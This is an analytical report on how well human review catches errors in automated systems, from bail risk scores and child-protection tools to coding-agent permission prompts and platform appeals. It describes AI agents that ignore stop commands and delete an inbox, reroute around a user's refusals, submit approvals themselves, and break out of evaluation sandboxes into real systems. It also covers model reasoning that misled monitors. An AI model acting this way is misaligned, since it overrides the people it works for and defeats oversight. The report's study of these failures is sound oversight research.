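Judges elsewhere have overridden scores in ways that made decisions less fair. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention after the scores were introduced. The paper also cites a study of Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained clerical errors. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent crimes.

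Some officials rarely override automated assessments. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment first, then press a button to confirm or change it. They agree with it 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of its positive predictions are correct. Most of this agreement may concern prisoners rated as low risk, so the two figures don't prove that staff approve the tool's mistakes. But because staff don't have to enter their own judgement, they can easily confirm an assessment without forming one.

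Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research on risk scores in criminal justice and finds that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This suggests that the right to override the scores has often let judges keep deciding as they did before, whether their earlier practice was good or bad.

### The European Commission's test of overseers

The European Commission's research centre tested whether human overseers correct discrimination, as lawmakers hope they will. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an ordinary AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair.

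Gaudeul and colleagues report that these overseers followed the AI's advice in 55 percent of cases, whether it was biased or not. If they had been filtering out discrimination, they would have followed the biased AI less often than the fair one. Decisions were less biased by gender when the AI was fair, but participants' own prejudices still affected the decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the participants had the power to prevent the harm but not the intention.

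The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) first summarised the experiment by saying that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) later stressed that they were just as likely to follow a biased AI as a fair one. Both summaries fit the 55 percent figure, which is far from rubber-stamping. Regulators are right to be suspicious of a reviewer who agrees with the machine 95 percent of the time, but this experiment shows that frequent disagreement isn't reassuring either. A company has to check whether reviewers disagree more often when the system is wrong.

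The task may also have been close to impossible for some participants. A biased recommendation about one applicant can look reasonable on its own, as each refused meeting did in the email agent example, where the problem became apparent only over a week.

### Child-protection workers who ignored wrong scores

The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be at risk of abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. At the highest scores, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to send an investigator.

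The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into the model, so workers had seen incorrect scores in some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that workers had investigated 66 percent of all the cases that the system had marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 percent of those that it had marked by mistake.

Workers did better still with scores that were too low. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of cases that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. They investigated cases that should have been marked mandatory about equally often whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later findings support these choices. After a visit, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families in the 11 to 15 range whose scores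 were too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

After the tool arrived, the workers' decisions followed its scores more closely than before, yet they noticed when it had gone wrong, which Green doubts that people can do reliably. However, they still investigated most of the families whom the fault had wrongly marked. The study also doesn't show that the workers were better than a working model, because De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly measured errors against the score the model should have produced, and that score can be wrong about a child.

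### A trial in which discretion improved results

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers in one county met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score, and they consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions where they had access.

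Children in the group with the tool had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The gaps in harm between richer and poorer children and between ethnic groups roughly halved, but those estimates are uncertain. Teams with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, with no detectable increase in harm, but Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample.

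This study tested whether an algorithm helps people make decisions, while the question about safety checks is whether people improve an algorithm's decisions. Letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills estimated what it would have done. They conclude that the teams with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have alone, both at protecting children and at treating groups fairly.

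How the teams used the score helps to explain this. They didn't investigate more of the families with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that because the tool summarised the family's history, the teams could pay more attention to things outside it, such as a recent change at home. The score predicted how much danger a child was in, while the workers could also consider whether a visit would help.

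### What these workers had

Both groups of social workers had information the algorithm lacked, whereas Sele and Chugunova's participants had only the model's inputs. The Allegheny workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data when the model was receiving zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the score was introduced would have caught as many errors.

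The tools were also modest. Allegheny's gave a number with no explanation, which may have led workers to go back to the records. Grimon and Mills think it helped that their teams knew what went into the score and discussed each case. These explanations are informed guesses, since neither study varied the conditions separately. The Dane County judge was also experienced and heard cases in person, yet the scores made no difference there, perhaps because bail rarely prevented anything.

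| | Child-protection workers | Programmers answering permission prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The call or report, and the family's records | Only what they open and read themselves |
| How often the answer is to act | About 30 to 45 percent of reports led to an investigation | Perhaps 1 command in 1,000 should be stopped |
| Time for a decision | Minutes | Usually seconds |
| Main job | Deciding about reports | Writing software |
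| Other people involved | A team, or a supervisor for some overrides | Usually nobody |

Programmers are worse placed in every row of the table, so the successes in child protection are weak evidence about ordinary permission prompts. They are more relevant to slower decisions, such as a moderator deciding whether to close an account. The moderator can read the user's messages, ask a colleague and take ten minutes. The closure can also wait until the next morning, as the social workers' reports did, unless the user is doing serious harm.

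The technical difficulty of the cases matters too. Vaccaro and colleagues found that involving people improved results when they were better than the AI at the task and worsened results when the AI was better. Anthropic's paid testers were far worse than its classifier at spotting clearly dangerous commands, so giving people like them the final say on those commands would probably do harm. Users start with an advantage, however, in judging whether they wanted a particular folder deleted. As models improve, human involvement will worsen more of the technical judgements, but users will still know things about their own wishes that they haven't typed.

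A reviewer can prevent harm more directly in a safety check than in a bail hearing. Bail seldom changed what defendants did, but a blocked command doesn't run, so correctly blocking one prevents the harm unless the agent finds another way to do the same thing.

The Allegheny fault also suggests that human reviewers can be useful in a way that average accuracy doesn't measure. Safety checks can lose their inputs too, as Claude Code's reviewer does when a user's instruction drops out of a shortened conversation. A person who reads the original conversation for even a small random sample of cases could notice that the check no longer receives all of it.

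## Usage records and accounts from people who oversee agents

The people in the approval experiments weren't risking their own files. Records of daily use cover people doing their own work, and more of them than any researcher could recruit. But nobody assigned these people to different ways of working, and click logs don't record why people clicked. Companies that sell coding agents own most of the largest records.

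### What people approve and refuse

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97 percent, without explaining the increase. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer things they didn't want. The mix of prompts may also have changed as more users wrote standing rules or moved to auto mode.

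A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, as in the earlier example. A perfect reviewer who cared only about safety would approve 99.9 percent of prompts, which is more than Claude Code users approve. Users who refuse 3 percent turn down 30 prompts in 1,000, and at least 29 of those are for harmless actions they didn't want for some other reason, such as a command that would take an hour. As with override logs, planted errors are a better test of attention.

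Claude Code can also write a plan and wait for the user's approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, and Anthropic interprets the contrast with the 3 percent as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but people could be equally picky about both, because a plan contains many choices and one bad choice is enough for a user to reject it. If a plan contained 16 choices and users objected to each with a probability of 3 percent, they would reject about 39 percent of plans. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a change, which takes the user one sentence.

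Other evidence does suggest that people judge an agent's direction more readily than its individual commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five percent said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task, 51 percent when it changes more than they asked, and only 34 percent when it is about to run a risky command. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users pushed back on the agent's output in 45.7 percent of turns but interrupted it in only 4.5 percent. A plan describes, in ordinary language, a goal the user already has in mind, whereas with a shell command the user must usually work out what it does and then whether it serves that goal.

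### Does approval become a habit?

Code review provides some independent evidence on this. Agents often submit finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person must approve before it joins the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such requests, 11,429 reviews in all, over about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews.

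Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because people who had only come to trust the agents would approve more while inspecting as closely as before. But better code would also attract more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality directly. Two other findings suggest that better code is not the whole explanation. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, although newer versions of the agents came out during the period. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. Even so, experienced reviewers may have learned to give agents the tasks that agents do well.

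The time between a request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the requests may simply have waited longer in a queue.

A recorded approval may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where coding agents worked through their users' accounts. Agents submitted the required approval for 71 merges into the main version of the product. The platform recorded these approvals exactly as it would a person's, and nobody kept separate notes of who decided what. The paper covers only one company, but any firm that counts approvals as proof of human review could have the same gap in its records.

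### Rules that remove the prompt

Approval rates cover only the prompts that users still see. Anthropic's figures up to June 2026 show that many users have arranged to see fewer.

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
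| Interactive sessions that began with permission checks switched off | 25% |

The first share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The third counts sessions, so a few people who start many sessions a day could account for much of it.

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow any use of programs such as `python`, which is nearly as broad. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of the people who wrote rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run nearly any command, and in the second, about half did.

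OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report, without giving a number, that "a sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed a command that launches another copy of Codex with its safeguards off. These users work at a company that builds coding agents, so they probably didn't choose these settings out of ignorance of what agents can do. Trębacz and colleagues blame friction from the default settings, which required approval for mundane network requests and simple scripts and made long unattended sessions almost impossible.

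New Claude Code users let about 20 percent of their sessions run with full automatic approval, and the share rises as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They have shifted from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. This is a reasonable way to catch an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it wouldn't have helped much against a script that deleted 450 files a second.

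Together, these records are better evidence that permission prompts don't work as intended than the approval rate is. A user who approves 97 percent of prompts may have read them all, but one who switches the checks off has decided not to read any, at least for that session. That decision may still be sensible when the agent is working on a copy of the project that the user wouldn't mind losing, and Anthropic's figures don't separate those sessions from the rest.

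Companies can also remove permission prompts without asking users to write rules. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox much like the one in Codex, prompts fell by 84 percent. That figure measures interruptions, not harm, but the sandbox's limits don't depend on how alert the user is.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often things went wrong under manual approval and in auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and had a model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first scale measured the severity of any harm, where 0 meant something reversible in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the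 user had asked for the action.

Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the software flags in each mode. Suppose it flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 263 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in about 6.3 of every 10,000 sessions in both modes (6.3 percent of 100 and 2.4 percent of 263). Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the software flagged in either mode. It might flag more in auto mode if blocked attempts, which do no damage, can trigger a flag. But agents in auto mode work much longer between interruptions, so they have more chances to do harm in one session.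 A comparison per action might therefore favour auto mode more than this one does.

Using a model as the grader creates further doubts, and Anthropic reports no human check of its grades. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined earlier happened because the classifier inferred more consent than the user's words gave. A grading model with the same weakness would record those actions as requested, so the 2.4 percent would not include them. In manual sessions, the user had often clicked "Yes" on the harmful action. Some of those users may have known exactly what they were accepting, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the grader treated a click as a request.

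The most serious problem is that users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, as Anthropic also recommends. An agent can delete rows from a live database only in a session with access to one, so if users move such sessions to manual approval, serious harm will be concentrated there however well they review. The gap at lower severities counts somewhat against this explanation, since access to live systems matters less for minor damage. Users' choice of mode may also have made manual approval look safer than it is, if people who still approve by hand are more careful in general.

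Anthropic also doesn't say what counted as manual approval. Since about half of command-line users have standing rules, many actions in the manual-approval sessions probably ran without a prompt. If so, the comparison is between auto mode and manual approval as people use it, which is fair for choosing a default. It provides little evidence about a programmer who has no such rules and reads every command.

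Anthropic could better measure the effect of auto mode by using its own change of default. On 14 August it began moving new sessions on its individual and team plans to auto mode, while large business customers kept the old default for a time. If serious harm per session fell among all individual and team customers, whichever mode they used, but not among large business customers, users' choice of mode would not explain the change. For now, the flagged sessions and the controlled experiment, in which nobody chose a mode, both suggest that auto mode is safer. Typical users are therefore unlikely to be much safer when they approve actions by hand, but the figures are a poor guide to how much safer auto mode is.

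### What developers say they do

Interviews can provide the reasons that logs leave out. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described setting limits before a task, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result, though they rarely watched it work. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and some found it so hard to correct an agent midway that they preferred to stop it and start again.

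Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because developers gave agents small, quick tasks and could check the result instead. Agents now work for hours on larger tasks. The same developers might watch them more today because mistakes are more serious, or less because watching for hours is tedious.

The developers relied on shortcuts when reviewing. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was right and skimmed the rest. Some trusted the agent most when they knew least, including one who released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Relying on the plan is the riskiest shortcut for safety, because even people who had examined the plan carefully would miss an agent's departure from it.

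A later study asked directly about permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

- 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6 percent said they skim them.
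- 20.6 percent said they approve by default.
- 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time.

About three quarters of people also said they check requests more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if people can tell from the request what kind of action it is, but it fails when a command with an ordinary name runs a destructive script, which players of the approval game and auto mode's classifier both tended to miss. Deadlines also weaken the strategy. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something described reading nothing.

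Another interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by a different route. He couldn't tell whether the new route complied with his refusals. Coding agents are meant to look for another way after a refusal, and users often want this. But a person who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean that it should do nothing that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users refuse an approach as well as a single action. Until users can do that, a refusal in the usage records doesn't show that the user prevented anything.

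The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues found little relation between how carefully developers review an agent's code and how carefully they review its actions. Sixty-four percent of the developers said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets to 36 percent for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Careful code review is no substitute for attention to approval prompts, since a command that leaks a password leaves no trace in the code.

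Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. One possible reason is that people who approve without looking have more such problems of their own to remember. The survey can't show that warnings make people careless, but it doesn't support the hope that hearing about these problems will make people read prompts.

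These interviews can show that a practice exists and why someone follows it, but not how common it is. Surveys give percentages, but these reflect only what people believe about themselves or are willing to admit. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 73 percent of survey respondents claimed to fully understand how their agents behave, while almost half the interviewees, who had to explain it aloud, described a partial understanding or none. The two groups were different people, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests treating the 47.7 percent who say they read carefully as an upper limit.

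Respondents may also be atypical, and some responses may not come from people at all. Wu, Wermke and colleagues received 583 responses and kept 203. They removed most of the rest because the respondent had finished implausibly fast, and others because the same person seemed to have answered twice or software had filled in the form.

### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and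 reviewed its labels.

User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge, with some reports in both groups. One such prompt asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Causes outside the user's review were more common. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding software, such as filters that an agent could get around, contributed to 218.

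Of the 290 reports, 80 (28 percent) came from sessions with prompts switched off. This doesn't show how dangerous it is to switch them off, because nobody knows how many such sessions ran without incident. If a quarter of all sessions begin with checks off, as in Claude Code, about a quarter of the reports should come from such sessions even if prompts prevent nothing. The comparison doesn't prove that prompts are useless either, since the two figures cover different products and periods.

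The collection also over-represents damage that people notice and are angry enough to write about. Where the user's awareness is known, 83 percent of users noticed the damage at once and 8 percent never did. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved stolen passwords or keys. Unnoticed leaks therefore probably make up a larger share of real incidents than of the collection.

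Reports are much better at showing how harm happens, and they help show what reviewing a plan could catch. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files it had been told to archive. A user might spot that in a plan. In 27 it misused a tool. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which the command line reads as the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. Nothing in the plan would have looked wrong, and many users would have approved the command too.

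The reports also show the risk of loosening a setting for one job. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40 percent involved some permanent loss.

### An inbox deleted and three actions stopped

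In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, but it began deleting messages anyway. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted her entire inbox. But Willison describes a screenshot in which the agent's commands targeted everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep.

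The screenshot also shows Yue trying to stop the agent. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and told it again in capitals, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

By Yue's account, the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software shortened the conversation to make it fit, which removed her instruction to wait. She called it a "rookie mistake". She had followed much of the usual advice, including testing on unimportant data, but her only safeguard was an instruction in the conversation. A permission prompt built into the software would have stopped the first deletion regardless of the conversation's length. In the collection by Zhong and colleagues, the same kind of loss contributed to 28 reports,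 and in 38 the model still had the instruction but did not follow it. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, Yue understood the danger and wanted to prevent it, but lacked the causal power to do so from her phone.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
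- In a long session, it tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- When an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control.

According to Anthropic, the agent then found a safer way or asked the user. The cases are believable and show that an automated reviewer can stop serious mistakes. But Anthropic chose the cases and sells the product, and it published no matching list of harmful actions that the classifier let through in the same period. It is also impossible to know what would have happened without the classifier. The employee who asked for read-only access might well have refused the administrator role if shown a permission prompt.

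Customers' figures have a similar weakness. Gusto found that about 10 percent of its sessions since mid-May included at least one denial by auto mode, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the 0.4 percent false alarm rate Anthropic reported in March, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto's figure could therefore be similar even if every denial were a mistake. The engineer who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure said the blocks he saw made sense. Gusto could check whether his experience is typical by having staff label a random sample of denials as right or wrong.

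## Human review after the automated decision

Human reviewers can examine an automated decision after it has taken effect, most often because somebody complained. Gusto could also do this by labelling a sample of old denials. A reviewer can reopen a wrongly closed account but can't restore a deleted folder that had no backup. In either case, the company can compensate the owner, and engineers can adjust the check to make the mistake less likely to recur.

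Reversible decisions can also cause permanent losses. A seller whose account is restored after two months has still lost two months of sales. A company can limit such losses by taking less away in the first place. For example, Anthropic lets people with banned consumer accounts log in to export their data, so those banned by mistake can keep their past conversations.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

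Companies that publish anything about their mistakes usually report how many appeals succeeded. Suppose a hypothetical company closes 10,000 accounts, 500 of them wrongly, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly. At first the appeal form is hard to find. Later the company puts a link in the closure notice, and more people appeal, both those whose accounts were closed wrongly and those whose accounts were closed correctly. The number of successful appeals rises, although the number of wrongful closures is still 500.

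| | Form hard to find | Link in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts wrongly closed | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals from wrongly closed accounts | 250 | 400 |
| Appeals from rightly closed accounts | 190 | 1,900 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 57% | 17% |
| Wrongly closed accounts that stay closed | 250 | 100 |

The link leads to 150 more corrections, but the reversal rate falls from 57 to 17 percent. Someone who saw only that rate might think the software had improved, even though 5 percent of its closures were wrong both with and without the link.

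The figures would also be the same whether the software had left 50 or 5,000 harmful accounts open, because the owners of those accounts have nothing to appeal. To find these accounts, the company needs reports from people who were harmed, or its own searches.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they see little beyond the software's score and reject most appeals, the low reversal rate the company publishes will reflect poor review rather than accurate software.

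### Accounts closed by Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers bans, appeals and reversals for the first half of 2026. The earlier figures below come from previous editions and from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
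| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

In the latest period, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise in reversals. The simplest explanation is that the software wrongly banned more people as it banned more accounts, but Anthropic's reviewers may have become more generous, or the mix of people appealing may have changed. Some reversals may also be second chances for people who did break the rules. In addition, some reversals counted in one period may come from appeals made in the period before.

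If the 42,000 reversed bans were the only mistakes, the error rate for the latest period was 0.4 percent. If the people who never appealed were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the rate was 10.6 percent, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably between the two. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but many wrongly banned people will give up or open another account instead of appealing. If one in ten wrongly banned people appealed, and reviewers judged all their appeals correctly, there were 420,000 wrongful bans, a rate of 3.7 percent.

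These figures don't show how many bans a person reviewed. Even if a person read every appeal, that would cover only 3.5 percent of bans, and Anthropic's help page says only that its safeguards team "can further investigate". People may have checked some of the other 11 million accounts before the ban, or none of them. Anthropic also doesn't break the totals down by reason, although it bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaches of its terms and for signing up from unsupported countries. A mistake about a user's location would need a different remedy from a misreading of their conversations.

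A large company can easily afford to review its appeals properly. At five minutes each, 398,000 appeals take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 35 people working full time for six months. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans in the same period would take about 1,000 people, but a company can estimate its error rate from a random sample. Independent reviewers could examine 1,000 randomly chosen bans in about 83 hours. They would find around 4 mistakes if the true rate were 0.4 percent and around 106 if it were 10.6 percent. Publishing the result would give users more information than four periods of appeal statistics have.

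### Appeals against social media platforms

Social media has a much larger record, partly because the Digital Services Act gives users in the EU a right to complain to the platform and then to go to an independent body. According to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), the European Commission counted in February 2026 that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions with platforms over two years, and that the platforms had reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million. Not every reversal was a person correcting a machine, because people made some of the original decisions, and the law lets platforms use software to help with complaints as long as it doesn't decide them alone.

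The independent bodies are a better test of human judgement because people outside the platform review the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, gives the most detailed figures. The centre handles disputes about platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff decide whether the platform followed its own rules, with some regard to human rights.

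| What the user disputed | Decisions made after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Users brought these disputes because they thought the platform was wrong, so the percentages don't measure how accurate its decisions are overall. But they show that the platform's own handling left many mistakes in place, at least by the centre's reading of the rules. In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's nude portrait although the photographer had blurred it as the rules require. The platform restored it in March 2026, about three months after the dispute began.

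Disputes about content left up show errors that Anthropic's figures cannot show. The centre disagreed with the platform in 70 percent of the more than 1,400 such disputes about hate speech. But somebody has to report a post first, so a threat in a private group whose members all approve of it is unlikely to reach the centre.

The centre found for the user by default in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions (72 percent) because the platform didn't send the content. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 of those disputes qualified for review, but the centre saw the content in fewer than 150. Some platforms said they couldn't find the post behind a suspension, and others sent the text of the user's profile instead. The centre's staff had the time and willingness to judge these cases, but lacked the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer.

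Default decisions can also make the statistics misleading. Counting them as defeats for the platforms raises users' success rate in the centre's cases from 59 to 88 percent, and the difference mostly reflects how often platforms answered requests. User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the cases it concluded, but in 72.1 percent of those where it reviewed the substance. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports these figures. Two of the co-authors work for User Rights, and platforms pay for the proceedings, so those two have some interest in showing that the bodies are needed.

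Winning may not change anything either, because the bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms. By User Rights' count, the outcome matched its recommendation in nearly 90 percent of cases at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide. If a platform removed a post about an election the week before the vote, a decision in the user's favor would probably come too late to matter, even if the platform complied.

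Early correction seems more promising. When a dispute begins, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before User Rights rules. This settled 35.8 percent of completed cases, though the rate was above half at one platform and about 2 percent at another. Platforms may reverse decisions because the explanation contains facts the moderation software never had, such as that a slur was a quotation. But they may also do so to avoid the work of defending a decision, and the figures don't distinguish between these reasons.

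Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use the rulings to adjust their automated thresholds and retrain moderators. This would help most where the same mistake recurs. For example, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 percent of the removals it examined under platforms' rules on restricted goods, so platforms have good reason to check how their software applies those rules. But most people whose posts were removed never went to the centre, so the 65 percent figure doesn't show how much more lenient the software should be.

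### Intrusions that nobody reported

Appeals depend on somebody noticing a wrong decision. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found serious mistakes that nobody had complained about. During tests of their hacking skills, its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had believed that the test environments had no internet connection.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest intrusions took place in April. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, and on 23 July Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. It stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had been able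 to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

The search took a day or so, but Anthropic didn't start it for about three months, and then only because another company had admitted to a problem. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs during the tests, or reviewing them more thoroughly, could have exposed the fault sooner. By late July, the organisations could only address what had already happened.

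Random sampling would have been little help here. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched, or about 1 in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six. Random samples can measure common errors such as wrongful bans, but a company has to search specifically for rare disasters, and it will miss any kind that the search wasn't designed to find.

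Anthropic used AI to search the runs it believed could have reached the internet, but the search missed one incident. In August, while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, staff found more runs that had been connected. Among them was a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of these, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed them. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

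People couldn't have done that work by hand. At one minute each, the 9.2 million flagged records alone would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. In a retrospective review on this scale, as with a filter that escalates cases at runtime, people therefore see only what the software passes on. However, a company can run the retrospective review again when it learns what the first one missed.

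Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought everything was a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their written reasoning. After testing how the models responded to altered evidence, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards carrying on and that they had been reckless.

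The reasoning could mislead an automated monitor too. Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on the three incidents from its July account. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real system was involved. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. A reviewer has more time after the event than at runtime, but the extra time doesn't help much if the reviewer relies on the reviewed system's own account.

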